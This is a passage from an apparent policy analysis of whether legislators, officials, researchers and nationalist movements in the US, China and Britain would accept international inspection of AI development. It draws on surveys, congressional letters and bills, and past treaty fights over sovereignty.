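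Nationalist opinion might well constrain Chinese leaders. The party bases part of its claim to rule on having ended a century in which foreign powers forced treaties on China and exempted their own citizens from Chinese law. Every Chinese pupil learns this history. Leaders who granted American officials a right of entry would give their critics, and rivals inside the party, an argument based on the party's own account of history. Chinese leaders do sometimes give way to public anger. In late 2022 they abandoned their strict Covid controls within weeks of street protests, although the controls were already failing to contain the virus.

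The opposite view is that leaders largely decide when nationalism becomes a problem. Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist, compared two crises in *Powerful Patriots* (2014). After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the authorities let students march on American diplomatic buildings and even supplied buses. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, they kept students off the streets while negotiating over the spy plane's crew. Weiss argues that leaders allow protests when they want to show a foreign government that they cannot easily back down. The tactic works only because the anger is real and stopping it is risky, so her account also allows that nationalism constrains leaders to some extent.

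For an AI agreement, the leaders' steering of public opinion looks stronger, at least until the agreement is signed. Data centre inspection is an obscure subject, and the AI worries Chinese people report most are about their jobs. The leaders would choose when to announce the agreement and how state media presented it, and they could easily arrange footage of Chinese inspectors entering an American data centre. Chemical weapons inspectors have been visiting Chinese sites since the late 1990s without becoming a public issue.

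Chinese negotiators might still say that their public would never accept surprise inspections. American negotiators would find it hard to tell whether this was true, because no existing poll could settle it, and the closest ones would be open to doubts about candour and sampling. If the Americans made the same claim about the Senate, the Chinese side could check it by counting votes.

Public opinion would matter most if something went wrong after inspections had begun. If an inspector stole a company's secrets, or an American team was in Shanghai during a confrontation over Taiwan, China's leaders would have to defend the inspections to an angry public or suspend them. Suspending them would probably be easier and would not require a vote.

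## What do legislators, officials and AI researchers think?

China's party leaders would decide on an inspection agreement before any vote, and in the United States 34 senators could block one. The opinions of a few hundred people may therefore matter more than the public's, but they are harder to measure. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking members of Congress, British MPs or senior officials whether they would let foreign inspectors into their country's AI companies. The available evidence is a handful of surveys on related questions, the bills and letters that politicians have backed, and joint statements by scientists.

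### Surveys of legislators and officials

Povaddo, a polling company, funded and ran an online survey of 301 policy professionals around the world between 28 March and 18 April 2024. It defined them as people who help shape, influence or analyse public policy in their daily work, so the group includes both government officials and analysts with no power over a treaty. Eighty-two percent said that AI needs more government regulation, and 68 percent thought their own country's AI laws were insufficient. Respondents tended to expect AI to harm global security and stability, which might make them receptive to an agreement between states. But the published findings on regulation cover only regulation within countries.

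Congressional aides, who do much of the work on legislation, have answered similar questions. *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a report from HillFaith, a website for congressional staff, says 77 percent of Republican aides and 96 percent of Democratic aides told the survey service CNCT Capitol Pulse that government rather than private industry should lead in regulating AI. A second HillFaith report, on another CNCT question, found that 57 percent favoured mixing federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. HillFaith does not report how many aides answered. The results show that the argument in Congress is largely about which level of American government should make the rules.

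British evidence is older. *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov survey of MPs for the communications network Appraise, reported that 44 percent were optimistic about AI and only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. MPs who don't feel they understand the technology are unlikely to have firm views on how to inspect it, although many have had briefings since.

For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur classified the views of 256 senators and representatives from their public statements and bills, then emailed every member to check her judgement. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive towards AI, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent seemed to hold the opposite view.

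Mathur calls the method inherently subjective. She first labelled a dozen more Democrats as critical, then moved them to the mixed group after their press staff objected. So the tracker measures how members want to appear. That is still useful because a senator's vote on a treaty is also public, although the tracker did not cover treaties.

### What members of Congress have signed

Members of Congress began to call for an AI agreement with China in September 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims: shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and talks between the two countries' researchers.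 None of these aims requires either country to admit inspectors.

Five days later 17 senators went further, asking Trump in a letter to discuss standards, monitoring and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces the letter. All 17 were Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

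The phrase "technological verification" doesn't mention inspectors, but it doesn't exclude them either. It could mean devices on chips that report how much computing they do, or satellite images of power plants, neither of which requires Chinese officials to enter American buildings. So a senator could sign the letter in good faith and still vote against a treaty with site visits.

The most detailed proposal is a bill by two California representatives, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, who was elected as a Republican. It would direct the administration to negotiate binding safeguards with China that cover model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and verification of compliance (IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*). Liccardo compared this to dealing with the Soviet Union, arguing that Americans should talk to China because their lives depend on doing so, not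 because they trust China.

Independent audits come close to inspection, though the bill's sponsors did not say who the auditors would be. The bill also forbids the experts who work on common testing standards to share proprietary information, sensitive security information or anything that would help a rival copy an American model. Those limits apply to technical discussions, but if Congress extended them to audits, auditors could not freely read training logs or code. The bill's supporters want China to prove its compliance and American companies to reveal very little, and an agreement with equal terms would have to reconcile these aims.

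*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules, and make it American policy to seek international agreements to the same end. Their summary does not explain how anyone would check compliance with those agreements. Casar has said he wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, which covers a conference in Washington.

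Casar argued that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious and slow Chinese companies, because they train their models on American ones. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, rejected the idea that America could limit itself and expect China to go along. Trump had already called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" and said that restrictions would help China.

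They disagree partly about the order of steps. Casar would have the United States stop first and verify China's conduct afterwards, which leaves him open to Guthrie's objection. Under the Liccardo–Kiley bill, American companies would give up nothing until negotiators had agreed on verification, so a Republican who shares Guthrie's worry could support it without changing his mind about China.

| Who | When in 2026 | What they want | How anyone would check on the other country |
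|---|---|---|---|
| 29 House Democrats | September | Talks with China, red lines, a crisis channel | Not among their four aims |
| 17 Democratic senators | September | A formal agreement with China | "Technological verification" |
| Liccardo and Kiley | September | Binding safeguards that both countries negotiate | Independent audits and verification of compliance |
| Sanders and Casar | September | A ban on superintelligence at home and agreements abroad | Not in the bill's summary, though Casar wants a verifiable treaty |
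| Senator Maria Cantwell | October | Federal safety standards and a crisis channel with China | Stronger "international oversight", without details |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | November | Federal safety rules for American AI companies | Not covered in their announcement |

Senator Cantwell's October plan calls for the US to work with its allies to strengthen international oversight of advanced AI systems, but it proposes only a hotline with China (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*). An international oversight body could fit this plan, but it might not include China, the government whose compliance Americans doubt most.

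The domestic bills show that some Republicans accept outside checks on AI companies when Americans do the checking. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is drafting the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI Act with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Jacobs and Beyer had signed the September letter on China, but they kept that subject separate from the bill. This may be good tactics, since the bill could lose its Republican support if it mentioned foreign inspectors.

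Seventeen signatures are far short of the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. If all 47 senators who sat with the Democrats in September 2026 had supported one, it would still have needed 20 Republicans. In the NOTUS tracker, at most 17 of 118 Republicans across both chambers (fewer than 15 percent) were critical of AI.

The House, which would have to pass any law giving inspectors a right of entry, looks more promising for supporters of an agreement. Democrats will control it from January 2027. Their new caucus chair, Ted Lieu, also signed the September letter, but the bill he is promoting has no international provisions. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order American companies to shut down dangerous systems (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

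### Britain's parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. It offered them one-to-one briefings, then asked them to publicly sign a statement in favour of binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 signatories from several parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The signatories make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, but the other members do not necessarily disagree with the statement, since many may never have had a briefing.

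ControlAI also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step, after which Britain would lead negotiations for a worldwide one. A worldwide ban would be hard to trust without inspectors, so Sobel has committed himself to a goal that probably requires them, though he hasn't had to defend them. He argued for the ban by saying that a country cannot be "truly sovereign" if it lets such a threat develop on its soil.

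### Researchers and company staff

Scientists have been more specific than politicians about how to check national AI programs. The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of invitation-only meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, signatories including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao called for every government to register large training runs on its territory. They also proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its regulations met common standards.

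Such an audit falls between cooperation and full inspection. Foreign auditors would examine the regulator, which would examine the companies. Civil aviation works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, which carry out the routine inspections of airlines. Auditors might still want to visit a company to check that the regulator does its job, but they would have much less reason to handle the company's secrets.

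At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants in the dialogues called for research funds to develop verification methods that protect confidential information. Governments would first use these methods to check AI developers' claims, and might later use them to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The participants had in mind independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. So these scientists accept some form of outside audit and, in principle, verification between states, but they have not endorsed short-notice visits to undeclared sites.

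Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They put verification at its centre because they assume that the United States and China won't trust each other. The draft is the work of a few committed people, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues would want such an agreement.

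The same caution applies to every signed statement. If organisers send a letter to 2,000 researchers and 200 sign, they learn that 200 people agree with it. The other 1,800 may disagree, may not have read it, or may worry about their employer. At the International Dialogues, the organisers also choose whom to invite, and they naturally invite people who take extreme risks from AI seriously. Signatories accept or refuse a whole text, so readers can't tell from a signature whether someone cared about the audit clause or merely tolerated it.

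Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems, but their questions are vaguer. In 2023 Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University polled 215 computer science professors at 65 leading American universities on the best entity to regulate AI. Newsio reports that 37 percent chose a new federal agency, 22 percent a "global organization or treaty" and 16 percent Congress. Respondents apparently picked a single answer, so some who chose the agency may have wanted a treaty as well. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found high trust in international organisations to steer AI in the public interest and low trust in Chinese technology companies. That would favour inspectors from a neutral agency, if researchers' trust extends to inspection of their own work.

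Employees of AI companies have mostly supported domestic limits. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) names two who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. They are Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for the company. Both spoke about the danger of superintelligence, but neither mentioned foreign inspectors. The views of two employees are also weak evidence of what their thousands of colleagues think.

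In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to pace their advances, and MeriTalk reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments weaken the claim that AI companies cannot work with outsiders on site. But a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement, whereas treaty inspectors would have a right to be there, and some might be Chinese.

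### Chinese scientists and advisers

Several of the Chinese scientists who signed the International Dialogues' statements are close to the government. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan, who also signed in Beijing, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how Yao, Xue and others built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

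Their signatures on a call for international audits are the strongest sign that influential people in China could accept outside checks, but they are not a sign that the government does. Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how the association is related to the state, and they think officials support it mainly because they want to take part in global discussions. The association was set up to represent China in those discussions. As of mid-2025 it did not appear equipped to test advanced models itself, although some of its member institutions test them. An audit of regulators would also require China to have a regulator with real powers over AI companies.

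Chinese officials have called for cooperation in general terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including a July 2026 speech in Shanghai in which Xi warned of loss of control and asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework". In 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. A consensus-based framework would presumably let China refuse any inspection terms it disliked.

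MIRI, which wants an agreement, looked for encouraging quotations but found none in which the speaker accepts foreign inspectors. Chinese officials may simply see no reason to concede inspections before negotiations start, and American officials haven't conceded them either.

### How far do elites differ from the public?

Elites usually have more confidence than other citizens in international organisations such as the United Nations and the World Health Organization. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen found this gap in *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), using parallel surveys in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The elites surveyed held leading positions in government, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society. The researchers traced the gap to differences in social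 status, political values and trust in institutions at home, and in whether people identified with their country or with the wider world.

If the same holds for AI, the diplomats who design an inspection agency may overestimate support for it. The seven-country experiment found no clear gap of this kind on AI rules, but the elites it surveyed were well-off professionals, not diplomats.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that scholars exaggerate the gaps between elites and the public. His *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* pools 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups mostly reacted in the same direction and to a similar degree. Kertzer also analysed 12 rounds of American foreign policy surveys spanning 43 years and found that many differences in attitude came from elites' characteristics,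 such as education and sex, rather than from their expertise.

Few senators will ever take part in a survey experiment on AI inspection. But if elites react much as the public does, as his first finding suggests, experiments on citizens give some idea of how senators would respond to the same arguments. The warning about China that cut voters' support for limiting AI in 2024 probably also works on politicians, who have heard it far more often.

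In Congress, party matters more than any general gap between elites and citizens. Republican voters are much more cautious about AI than Republican members of Congress. In Fox News's May 2026 poll, most Republican voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation, while most of the Republican members Mathur classified favoured AI and wanted little regulation. The two groups are closer on international coordination, since most Republican voters preferred the United States to act independently.

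### Do politicians read the public correctly?

Politicians who would privately accept inspectors may still vote against them because they think their voters wouldn't accept them. In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull, who later led the Maryland surveys, and I. M. Destler showed how wrong such beliefs can be. They interviewed 88 people who worked on American foreign policy, including 12 members of Congress. Many of them, especially in Congress, believed that the public had turned isolationist after the cold war and was hostile to the United Nations, foreign aid and peacekeeping. Kull and Destler then reviewed existing polls and ran new ones, and found that most Americans supported all three. They also polled four congressional districts that seemed likely to be exceptions, and found that opinion there was much like that of the country as a whole.

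Later surveys found similar errors. Researchers who survey foreign policy leaders and the public reported some of them in *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. When they described an intervention abroad that had NATO's support, 57 percent of the public backed it a moderate amount or a great deal, about 18 to 20 points more than the leaders had estimated. The 57 percent excludes another 26 percent who backed it a little, so the gap is harder to attribute to counting lukewarm supporters.

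These results are compatible with the confidence gap that Dellmuth and her colleagues found. For example, 70 percent of officials and 55 percent of citizens might trust an international agency, while the officials guess that only 35 percent of citizens do. The officials would then trust the agency more than the public does and also underestimate the public's trust.

Politicians could reasonably reply that they hear mostly from people who care enough to write or show up in person, and that those people also vote. Kull's polls measured what most people prefer, not whether a senator would lose his seat over a particular vote.

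It is unclear what would count as a correct estimate of public opinion on AI inspection, because the result depends on the poll question. If a Republican senator believes that most of his party's voters reject international arrangements, Fox's question on coordination supports him, but the Maryland survey's question on the AI treaty contradicts him. No published study has asked politicians to estimate public support for inspectors, and such a study would first have to choose which poll question to compare their estimates against.

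Lobbying could make policymakers' estimates of public opinion even less accurate. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about a hundred senior congressional aides and reported in 2019 that most misjudged their constituents' views on issues such as gun background checks and limits on carbon emissions. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors. AI companies would have a strong reason to be the first to lobby congressional offices about inspection.

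Better information can correct such errors. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters across New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were considerably more likely to vote as their district wished. A senator deciding whether to accept inspectors would need polls of their own state, and nobody has yet published any.

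## Why do nationalist movements oppose international oversight, and does that extend to AI?

Senators who voted against an AI inspection treaty would probably cite national sovereignty. American conservatives have used this argument against international agreements since the early 1950s, and in 2012 it stopped a treaty that 61 senators supported. The strongest version is that people in a democracy should live under rules made by officials they can remove, and that an international oversight body takes some decisions away from those officials.

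### The sovereignty argument

John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, warned in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000) that international bodies were eroding Americans' power to govern themselves. Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor, argued in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that law needs a state to enforce it and citizens who can hold that state to account. If an international agency ruled that a new kind of chip counted towards a country's limit, an American company that lost business could complain to its senators, but they could do little to the agency's officials except threaten to withhold America's dues. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the same point to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He told other governments that their own representatives should regulate AI, as America's would, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist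 controls on superintelligence at UN*.

The objection that international officials are unelected is strongest against bodies that write rules. An inspector who checks compliance with limits that Congress has approved has less discretion than many American regulators, who are also unelected. Leaving each country to itself also has risks. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that guarded borders don't protect Americans from a pandemic that somebody abroad designs with AI's help. American voters have no say over a laboratory in Hangzhou, but an agreement with inspectors would give their government a little influence over it.

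Opponents also fear that foreign officials would enter private companies and military sites and steal what they found. This fear has some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. John Yoo, another law professor, raised a legal objection in 1998, arguing that international inspectors of American chemical plants would exercise government power without the appointment that the Constitution requires.

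Besides limited access and warrants, treaties usually let a host country reject particular inspectors. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. The remaining risk is greater for AI than for chemical weapons plants, because a trained model is a file that an inspector could copy onto a few portable drives.

The third worry is that open societies obey treaties while their rivals cheat. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative defence think tank, argued that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In the institute's view, American courts would make American companies largely comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The institute compares China's expected conduct to that of Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the cold war.

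The nationalist argument that rivals will cheat is hard to answer when a treaty relies on unchecked promises. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. But that seems a reason to want inspectors. If American violations tend to come out anyway, through whistleblowers, lawsuits and newspapers, Washington would learn more from mutual inspections than Beijing would.

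The more difficult problem is what to do after an inspector finds a violation. Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a democracy may be reluctant to act on a violation because acting requires sacrifices and the evidence is usually disputed. The Versailles example supports his argument better than the institute's. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and reported violations, but their governments lost interest in enforcement. An AI treaty might need penalties agreed in advance to persuade people who share Iklé's concern.

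Finally, opponents say that treaty powers grow after ratification. Their best example is the European Union, whose court ruled in the 1960s that European law overrides national law, although the founding treaty did not say so. The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers also grew, but by consent. To get access to undeclared sites, it needed each state to accept a new protocol, and some, including Brazil, have not.

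An AI agreement could not easily copy that restraint. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit that made sense in 2027 might be useless by 2029 unless someone lowered it. If every change needed another US Senate vote, the treaty would quickly fall behind. If an agency could make the change itself, it would have the power that opponents expect it to abuse. Giving each major member a veto would protect American voters but also let China block changes.

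### One vote short in 1954

The fear that treaties could override American law had a basis in court decisions. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws to carry out a treaty even if it otherwise lacked the power to do so. In 1950 a California appeals court struck down a state law against Japanese landowners because it conflicted with the UN Charter, although the state's supreme court rejected that reasoning two years later. Leaders of the American Bar Association warned that UN human rights agreements could rewrite domestic law, and some southern politicians feared that the agreements would threaten segregation.

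Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment under which a treaty would have taken effect in the United States only through legislation that would be valid without the treaty. More than sixty senators sponsored the proposal in 1953. President Eisenhower opposed it because he thought it would cripple foreign policy, and his lobbying reduced support for it. On 25 February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text by 50 votes to 42.

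The next day the Senate voted on a milder text from Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, which would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could take effect as domestic law. The vote was 60 to 31, one short of two-thirds, so in this case the two-thirds rule worked against the nationalists.

The campaign was small but intense. A group called Vigilant Women for the Bricker Amendment brought hundreds of thousands of signatures to Washington. The little polling from the time suggests that most Americans hadn't heard of the proposal, so senators heard almost entirely from people with strong feelings, many of whom wanted the amendment.

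Supporters of the Bricker Amendment lost the vote but got much of what they wanted. In 1953, while trying to defeat the amendment, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised that the administration would not join the UN's human rights covenants. The Senate didn't approve the Genocide Convention until 1986.

### The disabilities convention of 2012

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities drew heavily on American law, mainly the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. President Obama's government signed it in 2009. Its supporters included veterans' groups and Bob Dole, the former Republican leader in the Senate, who had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. Dole came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair for the vote on 4 December 2012. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the two-thirds needed for ratification. All 38 opponents were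 Republicans, and eight Republicans voted in favour.

The opposition came largely from parents who homeschooled their children, who made up about 3 percent of American schoolchildren at the time. The Home School Legal Defense Association told these parents that UN officials could use the treaty to overrule them on what was best for a disabled child, and they flooded senators' offices with calls. Rick Santorum, a former senator who had run for president that year and whose daughter is disabled, campaigned with them. In September, 36 Republican senators, enough to block the treaty, had already signed a letter promising to oppose any treaty brought up between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

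The UN disability treaty would have given the UN very little power over the United States. A committee of experts would have read American reports and made recommendations, and the Senate's draft approval stated that the treaty created no rights enforceable in American courts. But the opponents' fears had some basis. In 2014 the same committee announced that the treaty required countries to abolish guardianship for disabled adults, which several member governments said they had never agreed to. The announcement was not binding, but it was the kind of expansion that home-schooling parents had warned about.

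Nobody seems to have published a national poll on the treaty before the vote, and probably few Americans could have described it. The 38 senators could vote as they did without majority public support, as long as they believed that the angry callers would remember their vote and that most of the treaty's supporters wouldn't.

An AI treaty with inspectors would be much easier for opponents to attack than the disabilities convention, since foreign officials really would enter American buildings. But it would also impose limits on China that no American law can. Opponents of the disabilities convention could fairly ask what the country gained by signing, because Americans already had strong disability laws.

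### The pandemic agreement

After Covid-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) started negotiating an agreement on preventing and handling the next pandemic. In May 2021, an expert panel appointed by the WHO recommended that WHO investigators get short-notice access to outbreak sites in any country. That would have been real inspection, but governments left it out of the agreement. The final text deals mostly with sharing samples, vaccines and technology, and bars the WHO from ordering countries to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

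Opponents of the WHO pandemic agreement warned of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators signed a letter urging President Biden to withdraw his support, when 34 would have been enough to defeat a treaty. In September the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have required the Senate to approve any such agreement. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and ended its part in the negotiations. The other members adopted the agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions.

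American polls were mostly about the WHO itself, not the agreement. In 2024 Pew Research Center found that around six in ten adults thought the United States benefited from membership, though Republicans were much less likely to think so than Democrats. Opponents were therefore probably a minority of the public, but they dominated the Republican Party, which then won the presidency.

Removing inspectors from the pandemic agreement did not satisfy its nationalist opponents. This suggests that if negotiators of an AI agreement dropped site visits to win over people who care about sovereignty, they could lose the means of checking on China and still face most of the same opposition.

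### Washington's position on AI

Trump's officials made the sovereignty argument about AI well before the events of summer 2026. On 24 September 2025, Kratsios spoke against global governance of AI at the Security Council, the day before the UN launched an annual dialogue on the subject. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy, though the UN had not proposed to do so. The UN's two new bodies, a scientific panel and the annual dialogue, are meant to assess evidence and help governments agree (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), and neither can carry out inspections. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told reporters that they were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign governments (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General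 Assembly*).

The US position hardened in 2026. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios said that AI would not lead to a better future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). He added that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, by which he largely meant American technology. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called for "innovation sovereignty" and discouraged countries from trying to build everything themselves (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Neither official seems to think that relying on American suppliers threatens a country's independence.

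In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and also rejected global taxes and global government (Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026)). More than 20 leaders, mostly European, had just called for mandatory safety tests and asked UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026)).

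Days later Trump agreed with Xi to set up a hotline for AI incidents, so he doesn't reject every arrangement with a foreign government. But when reporters asked about closer cooperation, he cited America's lead rather than sovereignty. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Unlike an objection to foreign authority as such, that objection might weaken if American officials came to think that China was level or ahead.

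Libertarians object for different reasons. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina, the best-known libertarian in office, told the General Assembly that government control of AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a similar argument in 2023 against proposals for a global AI regulator. People who hold this view object to inspection by the US government nearly as much as to inspection by an international body.

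### Conservatives who want limits

Many of Trump's allies disagree with him about regulation. In October 2025 his former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the call and a poll of US adults in which 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34 percent would allow it only once it was confirmed safe and controllable.

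In *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026), a reporter describes four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI in January 2026. Three of them were united against the technology investors who wanted to speed up AI. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked him for mandatory testing and government approval of AI models (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

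None of these nationalists seems to have accepted foreign inspectors. Steve Bannon told NPR that he wanted a domestic regulator, perhaps something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear technology after the Second World War. He also wanted to cut China off completely from American technology and remove Chinese citizens from American AI companies (NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026)), so he is unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors at those companies.

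Bannon spoke straight after Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington on 15 September. Both wanted tougher AI rules at home, but Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the technology from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Bannon's position makes sense if China's AI depends on the United States. He told NPR that Washington could shut it down because "we give them everything", and that Americans could then take their time over regulation. If he is right, China would have nothing worth inspecting. If Chinese companies can keep going with their own chips and research, his plan would leave them free to build the systems he wants to stop American companies from building. He would then have to choose between a race and an agreement with checks, and he hasn't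 said which he would prefer.

A few people on the right do want an agreement. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to use his dealmaking skills to get a strong agreement with Xi. Kevin Kiley seeks an agreement through his bill with Sam Liccardo. Neither the article nor the bill proposes letting foreign officials into American data centres.

### The midterm campaign

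Candidates in the November 2026 US midterms argued about AI mostly in terms of data centres and electricity bills. Two weeks before the vote, VOA's *From Soybeans to Data Centers, China Debate Hits US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) found that debate over China in close races centred on soybean exports, tariffs and the cost of powering data centres. At a rally in Ohio, Trump warned that if Americans turned data centres away, "They'll go to China."

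Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so the government could catch up, and proposed a one-year halt to new data centres in the state. In Texas the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, called for federal guardrails and tighter controls on chip exports, while the Republican, Ken Paxton, campaigned on protecting children from chatbots (ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026)). Neither roundup mentions a candidate who took a position on inspection or on any AI treaty. Hundreds of people ran, so one may have, but the issue did not decide races.

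Voters restricted or banned data centre construction in 46 of the 47 local measures that had been decided, according to The Standard's editorial *Tech backlash and diplomacy*. These voters were also defending self-government, against technology companies and a president who wanted the data centres built. The Standard hopes the new Democratic majority in the House will use its control of spending to push the White House towards talks with China on verifiable limits, but it also expects Democrats to tighten chip controls, which would make those talks harder.

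### Nationalists and critics in other countries

Nationalist parties in other countries don't all take Washington's position. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's right-wing party, Brothers of Italy, campaigns on national sovereignty, and her government abstained when the WHO adopted the pandemic agreement, citing states' sovereignty over public health. Yet Meloni told the UN in 2023 that AI needed global governance mechanisms to keep it within ethical limits. She didn't mention inspections, and Italy has few of the sites that inspectors would visit, so she gave up little by taking this position. Still, her example shows that a nationalist party can object to one form of international governance and support another.

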